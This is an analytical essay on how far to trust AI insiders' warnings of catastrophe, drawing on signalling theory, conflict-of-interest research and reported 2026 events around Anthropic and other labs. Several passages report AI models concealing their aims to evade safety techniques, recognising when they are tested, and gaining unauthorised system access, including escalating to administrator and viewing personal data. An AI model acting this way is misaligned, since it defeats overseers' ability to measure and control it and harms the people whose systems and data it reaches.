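Suppose an insider knows how dangerous a model is on a scale from 0 to 100. A lawmaker, who considers every level equally likely, wants rules as strict as the danger warrants, while the insider wants them 10 points stricter. If the lawmaker took the insider's figures literally, the insider would overstate the danger by 10 points. A lawmaker who expected this would subtract 10, the insider would respond by adding 20, and soon the lawmaker could learn nothing from exact figures.

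A vaguer message can still inform the lawmaker. The insider says "low" when the danger is below 30 and "high" when it is above 30, and the lawmaker responds with the middle of that range, 15 or 65. If the danger is exactly 30, the insider wants rules at 40, which is 25 points from either response. The insider prefers 15 when the danger is below 30 and 65 when it is above 30, so lying never helps. If the insider and the lawmaker wanted rules only 5 points apart, the insider could convey three ranges instead of two. If they wanted rules 25 or more points apart, the lawmaker could learn nothing from the insider's words.

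Sobel and Crawford proved that the sender in their model always reports a range instead of an exact value. They also showed that messages generally become more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, full honesty is possible when interests coincide, and messages carry no information when interests are directly opposed. Most AI insiders are somewhere in between, since they don't want to die in a catastrophe either. A listener can reasonably accept an insider's warning that the danger is greater than most people think, while putting less trust in an exact figure.

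The result depends on the listener knowing how far the two sides' interests diverge, so, as Cain points out in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a dissertation on conflicts of interest, the model leaves out listeners who are unsure of the speaker's incentives. The model also assumes that everyone is purely selfish, whereas many professionals dislike misleading people. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie, because others can verify what they say. An insider who publishes test records is closer to those models. The listener then has less reason to worry that the insider is making things up and more reason to ask which records are missing.

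### Statements and acts that are expensive to fake

An act can convey more than words if an insincere person would lose more than they gained by doing it. The economist Michael Spence set out this idea of a costly signal in a 1973 model of hiring, in which employers can't see which applicants are able. Suppose able workers are worth 2 units of pay to an employer and other workers are worth 1. A year of education takes effort equivalent to half a unit of pay for an able worker and a whole unit for anyone else. Employers offer 2 units to people with a year and a half of education and 1 to everyone else. Able workers study because the extra unit of pay outweighs 0.75 units of effort, but the others don't because they would need 1.5. Employers can then identify the able workers by their education, even if it taught them nothing.

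The signal works because the cost differs between the two groups. If studying cost everybody 0.75, everybody would do it and employers would learn nothing. Likewise, a sacrifice by someone issuing a warning is informative only if a person who didn't believe the warning would lose more from the sacrifice, or gain less from it, than a believer would. Guerrero recalls that the officials responsible for protecting China Southern Airlines' computers from the millennium bug were in the air as the year 2000 began. If they chose to fly, the choice was a costly signal, because an official who secretly doubted the repairs would have risked death, while one who trusted them gave up an evening. Until the plane landed, however, the flight could show only that the officials believed in the repairs, not that the repairs worked.

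American courts use similar reasoning about statements against interest. They generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the hearing and offered as proof of what it asserts. The federal rules make an exception when the speaker can't testify and the statement was so damaging to their money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In criminal cases, the court also requires supporting evidence if the statement exposes the speaker to criminal punishment.

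In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), a man caught with cocaine in his car had admitted his own part and said that the drugs belonged to someone else. The Supreme Court ruled that the exception covered only the parts of such a confession that harmed the person making it, since people often mix truth about themselves with convenient claims about others. A listener can divide an AI insider's statement in the same way. If an insider says "Our product is extraordinarily powerful and our safety tests are poor," the first claim might attract investors and the second might frighten them.

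This reasoning assumes that speakers know their words will hurt them, that they expect no larger benefit in return, and that the listener has identified their interests correctly. The sales manager's warning looked strong because it put a bonus at risk. If the manager had secretly accepted a job with a rival company, he or she would have had little to lose, and the warning might have helped the new employer.

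### Sincere people can be biased too

Costly signals and statements against interest help to show whether people believe what they say, but they can't show whether people's interests have shaped the belief. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the public wrongly imagines conflicts of interest as temptations to lie, as when a doctor knowingly recommends a worse treatment because it pays more. More often the doctor wants the best treatment for the patient, but the evidence is unclear and the profitable option looks as good as any. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which a person's wishes influence which evidence seems convincing.

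Doctors' preferences for their own care show that professional bias can be sincere. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, cites a survey in which 79% of male surgeons said they would choose surgery if they had localised prostate cancer, while 92% of radiation oncologists said they would choose radiation. The two treatments have similar rates of death and illness after five years. The doctors were choosing for themselves, so a wish to sell treatments can't easily explain their answers. Their training and daily experience probably made the familiar treatment look better.

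The evidence about AI catastrophe is ambiguous enough that people's stakes can affect how they read it. A safety researcher who has spent a decade on the problem may see an odd test result as an early sign of disaster, while a colleague who hopes to retire on company shares may see a glitch. Both may be honest. Many people also want their work to be momentous. That wish can make an engineer more inclined to believe that AI will cure every disease, or that it may end the human race, than that it is ordinary software.

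Lying and sincere bias weaken the likelihood ratio in the same way, because each makes a false alarm or a false reassurance more likely. The threat of punishment may deter a liar, but it does little to correct people who don't know they are biased. Correcting them requires someone with different interests to examine the same evidence. A large personal sacrifice is also weaker evidence against bias than against lying, because people sometimes give up a great deal for beliefs that their hopes or fears have distorted.

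### Do unpaid speakers have stakes?

A speaker with nothing to sell can still be biased. Barrios and colleagues cite research showing that papers by economists affiliated with central banks find larger benefits from quantitative easing, the banks' policy of buying bonds to stimulate the economy, than other papers do, and that government-funded studies find larger effects from government spending. Goldman warns that an entire research field may exaggerate the strength of its evidence to outsiders to attract funding, which is harder for a novice to notice than one person's consulting fee.

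Barrios and colleagues also surveyed economists and a representative sample of 1,500 Americans. Respondents rated how much they believed a finding, then learned of a conflict of interest. On average, trust fell by 27% for conflicts over money, 36% for career ambitions and 17% for political commitments. The largest drop, 52%, came when a company had supplied the data and kept a right to review the paper before publication. The researchers converted answers on a seven-point scale into these percentages, so the comparisons are more reliable than the exact figures.

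The size of the fee made little difference. A $10,000 consulting fee reduced trust by 37%, and a $1 million fee reduced it by 44%. Barrios and colleagues think this fits a suspicion of motivated reasoning better than a belief that researchers sell their results. Respondents also considered whether a finding suited its author. Trust fell by 32% when a Republican donor reported that access to abortion did nothing for women's earnings, but it did not fall significantly when a Republican donor reported that access helped.

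These results measure how readers react, not how biased the authors are, and the readers were biased too. When they learned that a trading-strategy paper's author had received $1 million in consulting fees, financial economists reduced their trust by 15%, while economists who study industry and competition reduced theirs by 36%. The pattern reversed when the author was a paid expert witness in a supermarket merger, a case in the competition economists' own field. Financial economists then reduced their trust by 39%, and competition economists by 23%. People seem to forgive the conflicts of interest common in their own field, so an AI researcher who vouches for the objectivity of other AI researchers may be forgiving theirs.

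Bauer et al. (2025) discuss the objection that non-financial conflicts of interest are an incoherent category, or too unlike financial ones to need a similar response. The objection has some force for a journal editor writing disclosure rules, since everyone has beliefs and nobody can declare them all. A listener has an easier task, and can ask the same two questions about an unpaid campaigner as about a shareholder. How readily would this person raise the alarm if there were nothing to fear? Would they notice and admit it if the danger turned out to be smaller than they had said? Listeners need to ask the corresponding questions about reassurances from critics who have built a reputation on calling AI overrated.

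### What happens when speakers declare their interests

People usually deal with a conflict of interest by disclosing it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed that disclosure can make matters worse. The experiment, which Cain's dissertation describes in detail, divided 147 Carnegie Mellon students into estimators, who guessed the value of the coins in six jars, and advisers, who told them what to guess. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30, while estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away.

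Estimators guessed how much money was in jars that held $18.16 on average, and the experimenters always paid them for accuracy. They paid some advisers for the estimator's accuracy too, and paid others more when the estimator guessed too high. In one version, the estimator read in large bold type, directly under the advice, that the adviser profited from high guesses. In another, the estimator received no such warning.

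| Average result | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Amount by which advice exceeded the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

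Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount their advice (strategic exaggeration), and that they may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned (moral licensing). Estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for this. Disclosure raised the advice by $4, but the gap between the advice and the estimators' guesses grew by less than $2.50, and even that increase may have been due to chance.

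The experiment had two weaknesses. Students tended to undervalue the jars, so exaggerated advice was sometimes closer to the truth by chance. That is why the average guess with disclosure came within two cents of the true average, even though individual guesses were so scattered that the typical error was largest in that condition. The fall in estimators' earnings also narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

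The researchers therefore ran another experiment, in which 261 people advised on or estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. These participants had better information, and each estimator kept the same adviser throughout. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports a study of the same problem. FORRT's entry of the same title, in an online atlas of replications, records a successful direct replication by Sunita Sah in 2019. She again found that advisers exaggerated more after disclosure, but little or no sign that listeners discounted more.

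In other experiments, however, disclosure reduced bias when listeners could see afterwards how good the advice had been, when they could punish bad advisers, or when advisers were reminded to put clients first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments often made it obvious that an adviser was lying, whereas real advisers can usually claim they made an honest mistake. The objection applies strongly to forecasts of AI catastrophe, which may take decades to test. Sah concludes from her own research that disclosure improves advice where a profession's norms favour the client and worsens it where they favour profit.

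Disclosure can also pressure the listener to follow the advice. On a ferry from Long Island to Connecticut, a man working with Sah's team offered passengers a choice between $5 and a lottery worth less than that on average. When he gave no advice, 8% chose the lottery, and when he recommended it, 20% did. When he added that he would receive a bonus if they chose it, they trusted him less, but 42% chose it. Some didn't want to imply that he was biased, and others didn't want to cost him his bonus. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found the same combination of lower trust and greater compliance. In one of their experiments, 84% of listeners followed bad advice when the adviser personally disclosed the conflict, compared with 52% when someone else disclosed it.

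Listeners can also discount advice too heavily. Sah and Feiler (2020) found that people penalised advisers for disclosing a conflict even when the advice was good. But when the Cleveland Clinic wrote to patients about their doctors' financial ties to industry, 57% of them knew about the ties afterwards, yet they trusted their doctors as much as other patients did. *Disclosures About Disclosures* (Taha and Petrocelli, 2015) suggests that people may take disclosing a conflict as a sign of honesty.

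Someone reading an AI warning in a newspaper feels little of the ferry passengers' embarrassment, but a number in the warning can still influence them. Cain and Don Moore asked 112 students to estimate the population of the United States after suggesting a figure 50% too high or too low. Some students also learned that the suggestion came from a person trying to push their answer in that direction. Across this and similar questions, the suggested numbers strongly influenced the answers, and warning students about the source made no significant difference. An insider's estimate of "10%" may influence readers in the same way, even if they know the insider owns shares. Readers who write down their own estimate first can at least see how far it moves after they read the insider's, and ask whether the evidence justifies the change.

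## Do AI companies gain or lose by saying their product could be catastrophic?

A speaker's self-interest makes a warning less credible only if the speaker gains by giving it, and people disagree about whether AI companies do. Critics say that talk of catastrophe sells the product. Others reply that it brings lawsuits, hostile politicians and demands for bans.

### How a warning could pay

The simplest argument that companies gain is that warning of danger makes their product sound powerful. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, reasons that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history. He jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. He thinks the warnings help sell AI whether or not the people who give them intend that.

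*Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) is more suspicious, treating stories of rogue AI as a way for companies to win press coverage and impress investors. Emily Bender likewise regards predictions of doom and promises of abundance as forms of the same hype. The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that takes such boasts at face value, and Jones applied it to the September warnings.

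These arguments fit investors better than ordinary customers. Serazio studied more than seventy commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The ones he mentions offer help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. If companies thought fear of extinction sold AI to the public, they would presumably use it in their advertisements. Business customers differ from both groups because they want a supplier they can trust. Dario Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to businesses.

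Warnings may also lead to rules that hurt a company's rivals. In the 1980s the economist Bruce Yandle described alliances of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. In the AI version, safety campaigners are the Baptists and the largest companies are the bootleggers. If a new law required a $10 million safety audit, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the audit, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 20%.

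In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in October 2024, the AI researcher Andrew Ng accused companies training large models of pushing governments to burden their competitors with new rules, including developers who let anyone download their models. He added that people who warn of AI's dangers can attract attention, present themselves as saviours, or build a business helping others comply with the rules. In 2025, David Sacks, a technology investor who was then advising the White House, accused Anthropic of the same strategy.

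This kind of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves, depends on what the law requires. A rule that applied only to the largest models would cost a start-up with smaller models nothing. Bootleggers profited from the alcohol bans that Baptists supported, but those profits don't show that the Baptists were wrong about drink. Ng concedes that it is hard to guess any particular person's motives, and says he prefers to argue about the effects of policies.

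### Do warnings distract from present harms?

Many critics argue that talk of extinction also helps companies by drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as misinformation, bias and loss of privacy. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set this out step by step. The argument starts from four supposed effects of discussing extinction:

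1. hype and investment increase;
2. technology executives dominate debates about policy while arguing that they should regulate themselves;
3. companies steer public discussion towards the future;
4. politicians concentrate on laws about future AI.

It then adds that these effects distract people from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that the warnings caused the surge in AI investment in 2023, when funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew almost eightfold to $25.2 billion. ChatGPT had appeared shortly before, and its success would explain both the money and the worry. Extra money could also support work on both present and future harms. Many academics, politicians and campaigners have signed the same warnings as AI executives without sharing their financial interests, which counts against the claim that executives dominate the debate.

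Companies can use the distraction argument too. Nick Clegg, while head of global affairs at Meta, said that AI's current problems deserved our full attention and dismissed many predictions about its future abilities as speculative. This view suited a company building more capable models. If talk of extinction does distract people, that is a reason to talk about it less, but it doesn't affect whether AI could cause extinction.

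### What a warning can cost

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing more advanced AI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) bases much of their case on the defendants' own words. It quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, predicting in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. It also quotes Elon Musk of SpaceX comparing AI development to summoning a demon, and Amodei putting the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%.

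Two days earlier, Anthropic had told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. The plaintiffs quoted that too, and after listing such statements they wrote, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that advocacy groups accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems, in breach of California's unfair competition law. According to *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), published the next day, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over AI Slowdown Pact* (Tanaka, 2026) describes an earlier suit with the opposite complaint, filed in September by four subscribers who allege that Anthropic, OpenAI,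 Google and SpaceX's AI business agreed to slow AI down.

Warnings can also make political enemies. Donald Trump mocked Amodei in September as a "perfect little angel". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts or staff visas. The British politician Darren Jones called for a treaty on superintelligence whether the warnings were true or "marketing hype", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Such a treaty could bind even a company that had exaggerated the danger to impress investors.

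The harm to Anthropic's share offering is harder to see. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the company less because its legal form requires it to weigh the public good against profit. But after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Primack's *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* (2026) cited several sources who said the company would still probably go public that year. Anthropic published its filing six weeks later.

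The lawsuit makes future warnings more informative than past ones. When Altman made his remark in 2015, he had little reason to expect that a plaintiff would use it against his company eleven years later, so making it seemed to carry little risk. An executive who says the same thing today knows that lawyers are collecting such statements.

### Most technology chiefs play the danger down

If warnings of extinction were good for business, we would expect the heads of the biggest technology companies to give them. In December 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely compared their public statements in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in Obsolete. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, and they had all done very well since ChatGPT's release. He found that Elon Musk was the only serving head of a large technology firm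 who had explicitly said that AI threatened human survival.

Most of the others dismissed the idea or avoided it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, said it was overhyped. Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, compared AI to a microwave oven. Tim Cook of Apple called for regulation but didn't answer a question about extinction. Sundar Pichai of Google came closest to Musk, saying humanity might at some point lose control of the technology.

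Lovely's comparison is good evidence against the idea that the whole industry profits from fear, but weaker evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI. Apple and Amazon already had customers and cash, while a young company had to persuade investors that an unproven technology would change the world. Lovely answers that AI companies no longer needed doomsday fears to attract money or engineers, if they ever had. The situation has also changed since 2024. The plaintiffs in the November lawsuit quote Zuckerberg as saying superhuman AI raises concerns about whether humanity will keep control of it.

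The AI researcher David Krueger disputes the argument that these warnings are marketing. He told Canadian politicians that worries about extinction from AI go back decades, long before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The companies therefore can't have invented the idea to sell products, although they could still have adopted or exaggerated it for that purpose. Krueger allows that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate, but he thinks they are mainly frightened of what they expect to build within a few years. He thinks they want someone to stop the race but don't believe anyone can.

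### What each account predicts

Companies might warn about their products because doing so is good for business (the marketing account) or because they believe the warnings (the sincerity account). Both accounts are easy to defend from the warnings alone, so it helps to ask what else we would expect to see if each were true.

| Where to look | If the warnings are marketing | If the warnings are sincere |
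|---|---|---|
| Private remarks | Executives are calmer in private than in public | Executives are at least as worried in private |
| Lobbying | The company supports rules that burden its rivals and resists rules that bind it | The company supports binding rules even when they are costly to it |
| Securities filings | The danger helps to sell the shares, but the company avoids specific claims that could lead to liability | The company describes the danger as plainly to investors as to everyone else |
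| Spending on safety | The company pays for safety work that also helps sales | The company sometimes gives up sales for safety |

### Private remarks

The little that outsiders know about private conversations suggests that insiders' warnings are sincere. Lovely asked an employee of a leading AI company whether the founders took the risk of extinction seriously. The employee, who had discussed it privately with "basically everyone relevant", replied that the concern was usually genuine. Lovely also retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* about a 2014 meeting where Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. He evidently thought such warnings were bad for business.

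This evidence is open to doubt because an executive who privately thought the warnings were nonsense would say so only to people likely to keep quiet, and the employee might have reasons to protect the founders' reputations.

AI executives' older statements about risk are useful evidence because they had less to sell when they made them. In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI's launch, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He became more optimistic as the company grew. By November 2023 he said he didn't think we would all go extinct, and his 2024 essay on the future of AI didn't mention extinction. Amodei also published a long, optimistic essay that year, partly to counter his reputation as a "doomer". If warnings were mainly advertising, both men should have warned more as they had more to sell. Lovely thinks pressure from investors,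 lawyers and regulators made them more cautious about what they said, though he accepts that their views may have changed.

The events of 2026 fit the marketing account better. In September, only weeks before Anthropic's share filing, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced models (PBS News, *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). But the essay also followed a summer in which AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers without human instruction, so either worry or commercial calculation could explain its timing.

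### Lobbying and the leaked bill

Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that Lovely describes as the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States. OpenAI's opposition is some evidence against both the view that its warnings were a plan to bring in strict regulation and the view that its main concern was safety.

Anthropic's lobbying became public in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping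 its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Outside evaluators would check the models, but the AI companies could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill. He finds Anthropic's version much weaker, because evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. The draft would require the court to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of failing to block it. The Commerce Department could never set standards for what counts as safe. Hashim concludes that Anthropic's business interests outweighed its safety concerns, though he considers the draft better than the FRONTIER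 Act on company security, escaped models and AI that does AI research.

Anthropic defended the draft as a set of sensible policies it had advocated openly since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026). After the criticism, the company's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

The draft counts against the claim that Anthropic wants strict rules to crush smaller rivals, because a start-up could more easily afford self-certified evaluators who compete on price than licensed ones. The draft fits a different kind of regulatory capture, in which a company helps to write weak rules for itself. But critics can't treat a call for strict rules and a call for weak ones as equally good proof that the warnings are marketing, because if any lobbying position would confirm that claim,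 the position the company actually took is no evidence for it.

The draft is also evidence against the idea that Anthropic puts safety above its own interests, but it is weaker evidence about whether the company's leaders believe in the danger. Hashim quotes Zvi Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic fears the government's power over it more than a government too weak to control the industry. Anthropic had reason for that fear, since it was already fighting the Trump administration in court. People can believe in a danger and still distrust the officials who would police it.

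### The share-offering documents

Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sell the shares if the filing misstates something important or misleads by leaving out a fact. The State of AI argued in September that Anthropic had risked little by talking about extinction for five years, and that it would now have to put its beliefs into a document signed by its officers and directors.

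According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company shared this concern. The company also said that its models were getting better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims, which might make their safety harder to measure.

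Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the risk section of Anthropic's filing at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Length alone proves little, because the section also covers ordinary matters such as the cost of computing. Lawyers also have good reason to include every possible risk, since investors who lose money may sue over a danger the company left out but seldom sue because a filing was too gloomy. However, SpaceX also builds advanced AI and has the same reason to be thorough, and its risk section is only 38 pages long. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages in Anthropic's.

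The threat of liability adds the most credibility to specific statements about the past. Mills reports that Anthropic admitted that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and looked at someone's personal information. A false account of such an event would be easy to disprove and embarrassing to defend, whereas hardly any future event would disprove the statement that AI "could" threaten humanity. A listener should therefore give much more weight to the admission than to the general warning.

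Mills calls Anthropic's IPO filing unusually candid, while Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the danger. Both can be right, because Mills is comparing it with other companies' filings and Mowshowitz is comparing it with what Anthropic's staff say elsewhere. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it says little about the risks to everyone else. The filing mentions extinction among the reasons not to buy shares, and the founders' letter to investors promises to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. This doesn't fit the simple marketing account, in which Anthropic would use fear to sell its shares.

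### Giving up money for safety

A company's total safety budget is a poor test of whether its warnings are sincere. Research that makes a model more reliable may prevent a disaster and also please customers, so we would expect a company to pay for it either way. Turning down profitable work is better evidence that a company believes its warnings.

In its dispute with the Pentagon, which Nolan describes, Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump said that he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War later labelled the company a security risk. Anthropic warned investors that it might lose customers because of the dispute. This shows that its leaders will sometimes accept financial losses for a principle.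 But the principle concerned how people use AI, so it is only indirect evidence of what they believe about extinction.

Mowshowitz finds Anthropic less willing to make sacrifices over catastrophic risk. He reads the filing as showing that the company will accept outside evaluators but will slow down only if its competitors do too. He also says that its main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Critics see a company racing to build what it claims to fear. Krueger offers two explanations that are compatible with sincere fear: executives think someone else will build it if they don't, and they want to make a great deal of money. Sincere and insincere executives would both keep building under those conditions, so the decision to continue is weak evidence about their sincerity.

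### A warning can be sincere and profitable

Serazio thinks the warnings can be "both alarmist and advertising", and most of the evidence fits that view. How a mixed motive affects a warning's value depends on whether the company gains or loses overall by issuing it.

Suppose that executives who neither gain nor lose by warning would warn 60% of the time if their next model had a dangerous ability and 10% of the time if it didn't. As in the earlier example of the sales manager, a listener starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that it does. Suppose also that if executives gain by warning, half of those who would have kept quiet will warn, and if they lose by warning, half of those who would have warned will keep quiet.

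| | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 60% | 10% | 6 | 24% | 2.3% |
| Warnings pay | 80% | 55% | 1.5 | 7% | 2.3% |
| Warnings are costly | 30% | 5% | 6 | 24% | 3.7% |

A warning is much weaker evidence of danger when the company gains from giving it, because the incentive produces so many false alarms. When the company loses by it, a warning is as informative as one from someone with no stake in the matter, but silence is less reassuring. This assumes that the prospect of loss deters executives equally whether or not the danger is real. If companies with more to hide worked harder to suppress warnings, any warnings that came out would be weaker evidence.

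A warning that is profitable to give can therefore still be evidence, but it is weaker evidence even if the executive means it. Someone who has expected catastrophe for years might also give the same warning whatever the latest model could do. Altman, for example, was already alarmed in 2015, before his company had built anything, so his alarm then can't have come from what he saw there. A change in what such a person says, or a report of a particular event, is better evidence than another repetition of the same fear.

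### What an employee gains

Even if a warning helps a company, an employee who gives one may gain very little. If a warning raised Anthropic's share price by 1%, a founder with nearly $20 billion in shares would gain almost $200 million. An employee with $2 million in shares would gain $20,000, and one person's warning is unlikely to move the price that much. The employee might also lose friends at work or a chance of promotion. Marketing is therefore a less convincing explanation for employees' warnings than for founders' warnings. Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt.

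Employees can have their own reasons to warn, separate from the company's. The leaked bill is evidence about what Anthropic's leaders and lobbyists want from Congress, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a researcher at the company is honest.

### Companies and investors that reassure

The same questions apply to reassurances. Nvidia made most of the chips used to train large AI models, and its value rose about eightfold in the two years after ChatGPT's release. In the first of those years, Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. He had good business reasons to be calm whether or not AI was dangerous, so his calm was weak evidence that it was safe. Tobacco companies had similar reasons when they publicly denied that smoking was harmful. Huang's remarks to another audience, which Lovely also quotes, are more informative. He said that no AI should be able to learn without a human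 in the loop, which suggests he saw risks in AI that a microwave doesn't have.

Investors who call the warnings a plot to capture regulators often have money in companies that strict rules would hurt. Sacks may be right to accuse Anthropic of this, but a listener should ask whether he would have said the same if the company's fears were well founded.

Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* points out that executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman spent years saying that their product might end the world. After a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, complained that some of the talk about AI was irresponsible and said the industry needed to do a much better job of explaining why AI would be good for people. Fear of more violence is an understandable reason to tone down the warnings, but it is not evidence that the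 technology has become safer.

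## What does it show when an insider resigns to give a warning?

Employees who resign to give a warning give up their jobs, and sometimes unvested shares, which executives who warn can keep. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had worked for three years, mostly at OpenAI, on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he had spent only four months at Anthropic and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested (become his to keep). He still held equity in OpenAI.

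Coxon announced his departure in seven posts on X. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he wrote that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized" the stakes for civilisation. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing to build superintelligence first because they thought no rival would act as responsibly.

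But he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would happen later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. This admission makes him more believable, since it weakened his case and he could have left it out. It also means his charge that Anthropic is irresponsible rests mostly on a prediction. The admission does little to clear the company, though, because someone who spends four months training models may never see how managers decide whether a model is safe to release.

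### What colleagues could confirm

Coxon's statements differ in who could check them.

| What Coxon said | Kind of claim | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and senior people admit their fear in private | Report of colleagues' beliefs | Those colleagues |
| Models know when people are testing them | Report of his own experience | Anyone with enough access to the models |
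| He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead | Report of his own experience | Staff who see more of the company |
| Pressure to race makes companies cut corners | Forecast about companies | Investigators, if it happens |
| AI systems will soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power | Forecast about technology | Nobody yet |
| The remedy may include a temporary ban on improving AI's abilities | Advice | Nobody, because it depends partly on values |

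Two people still at Anthropic confirmed the claim about beliefs. Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct. Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, perhaps within a few years. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. The Axios journalists had talked to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months and found them increasingly frightened.

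A former employee may have a grudge, and serving employees may want to protect their shares or their standing with the boss. These motives would bias their accounts in different ways, so it would be surprising if they had led all three men to misdescribe their colleagues in the same way. The confirmation is weaker for OpenAI. According to paddo, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the time called for "extreme caution", but he could think that without expecting anyone to die.

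Colleagues such as Hubinger and Marks could not confirm Coxon's forecast in the same way, because it concerned events that had not yet happened. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) quotes his prediction that "superhuman systems" would soon revolutionise any field overnight.

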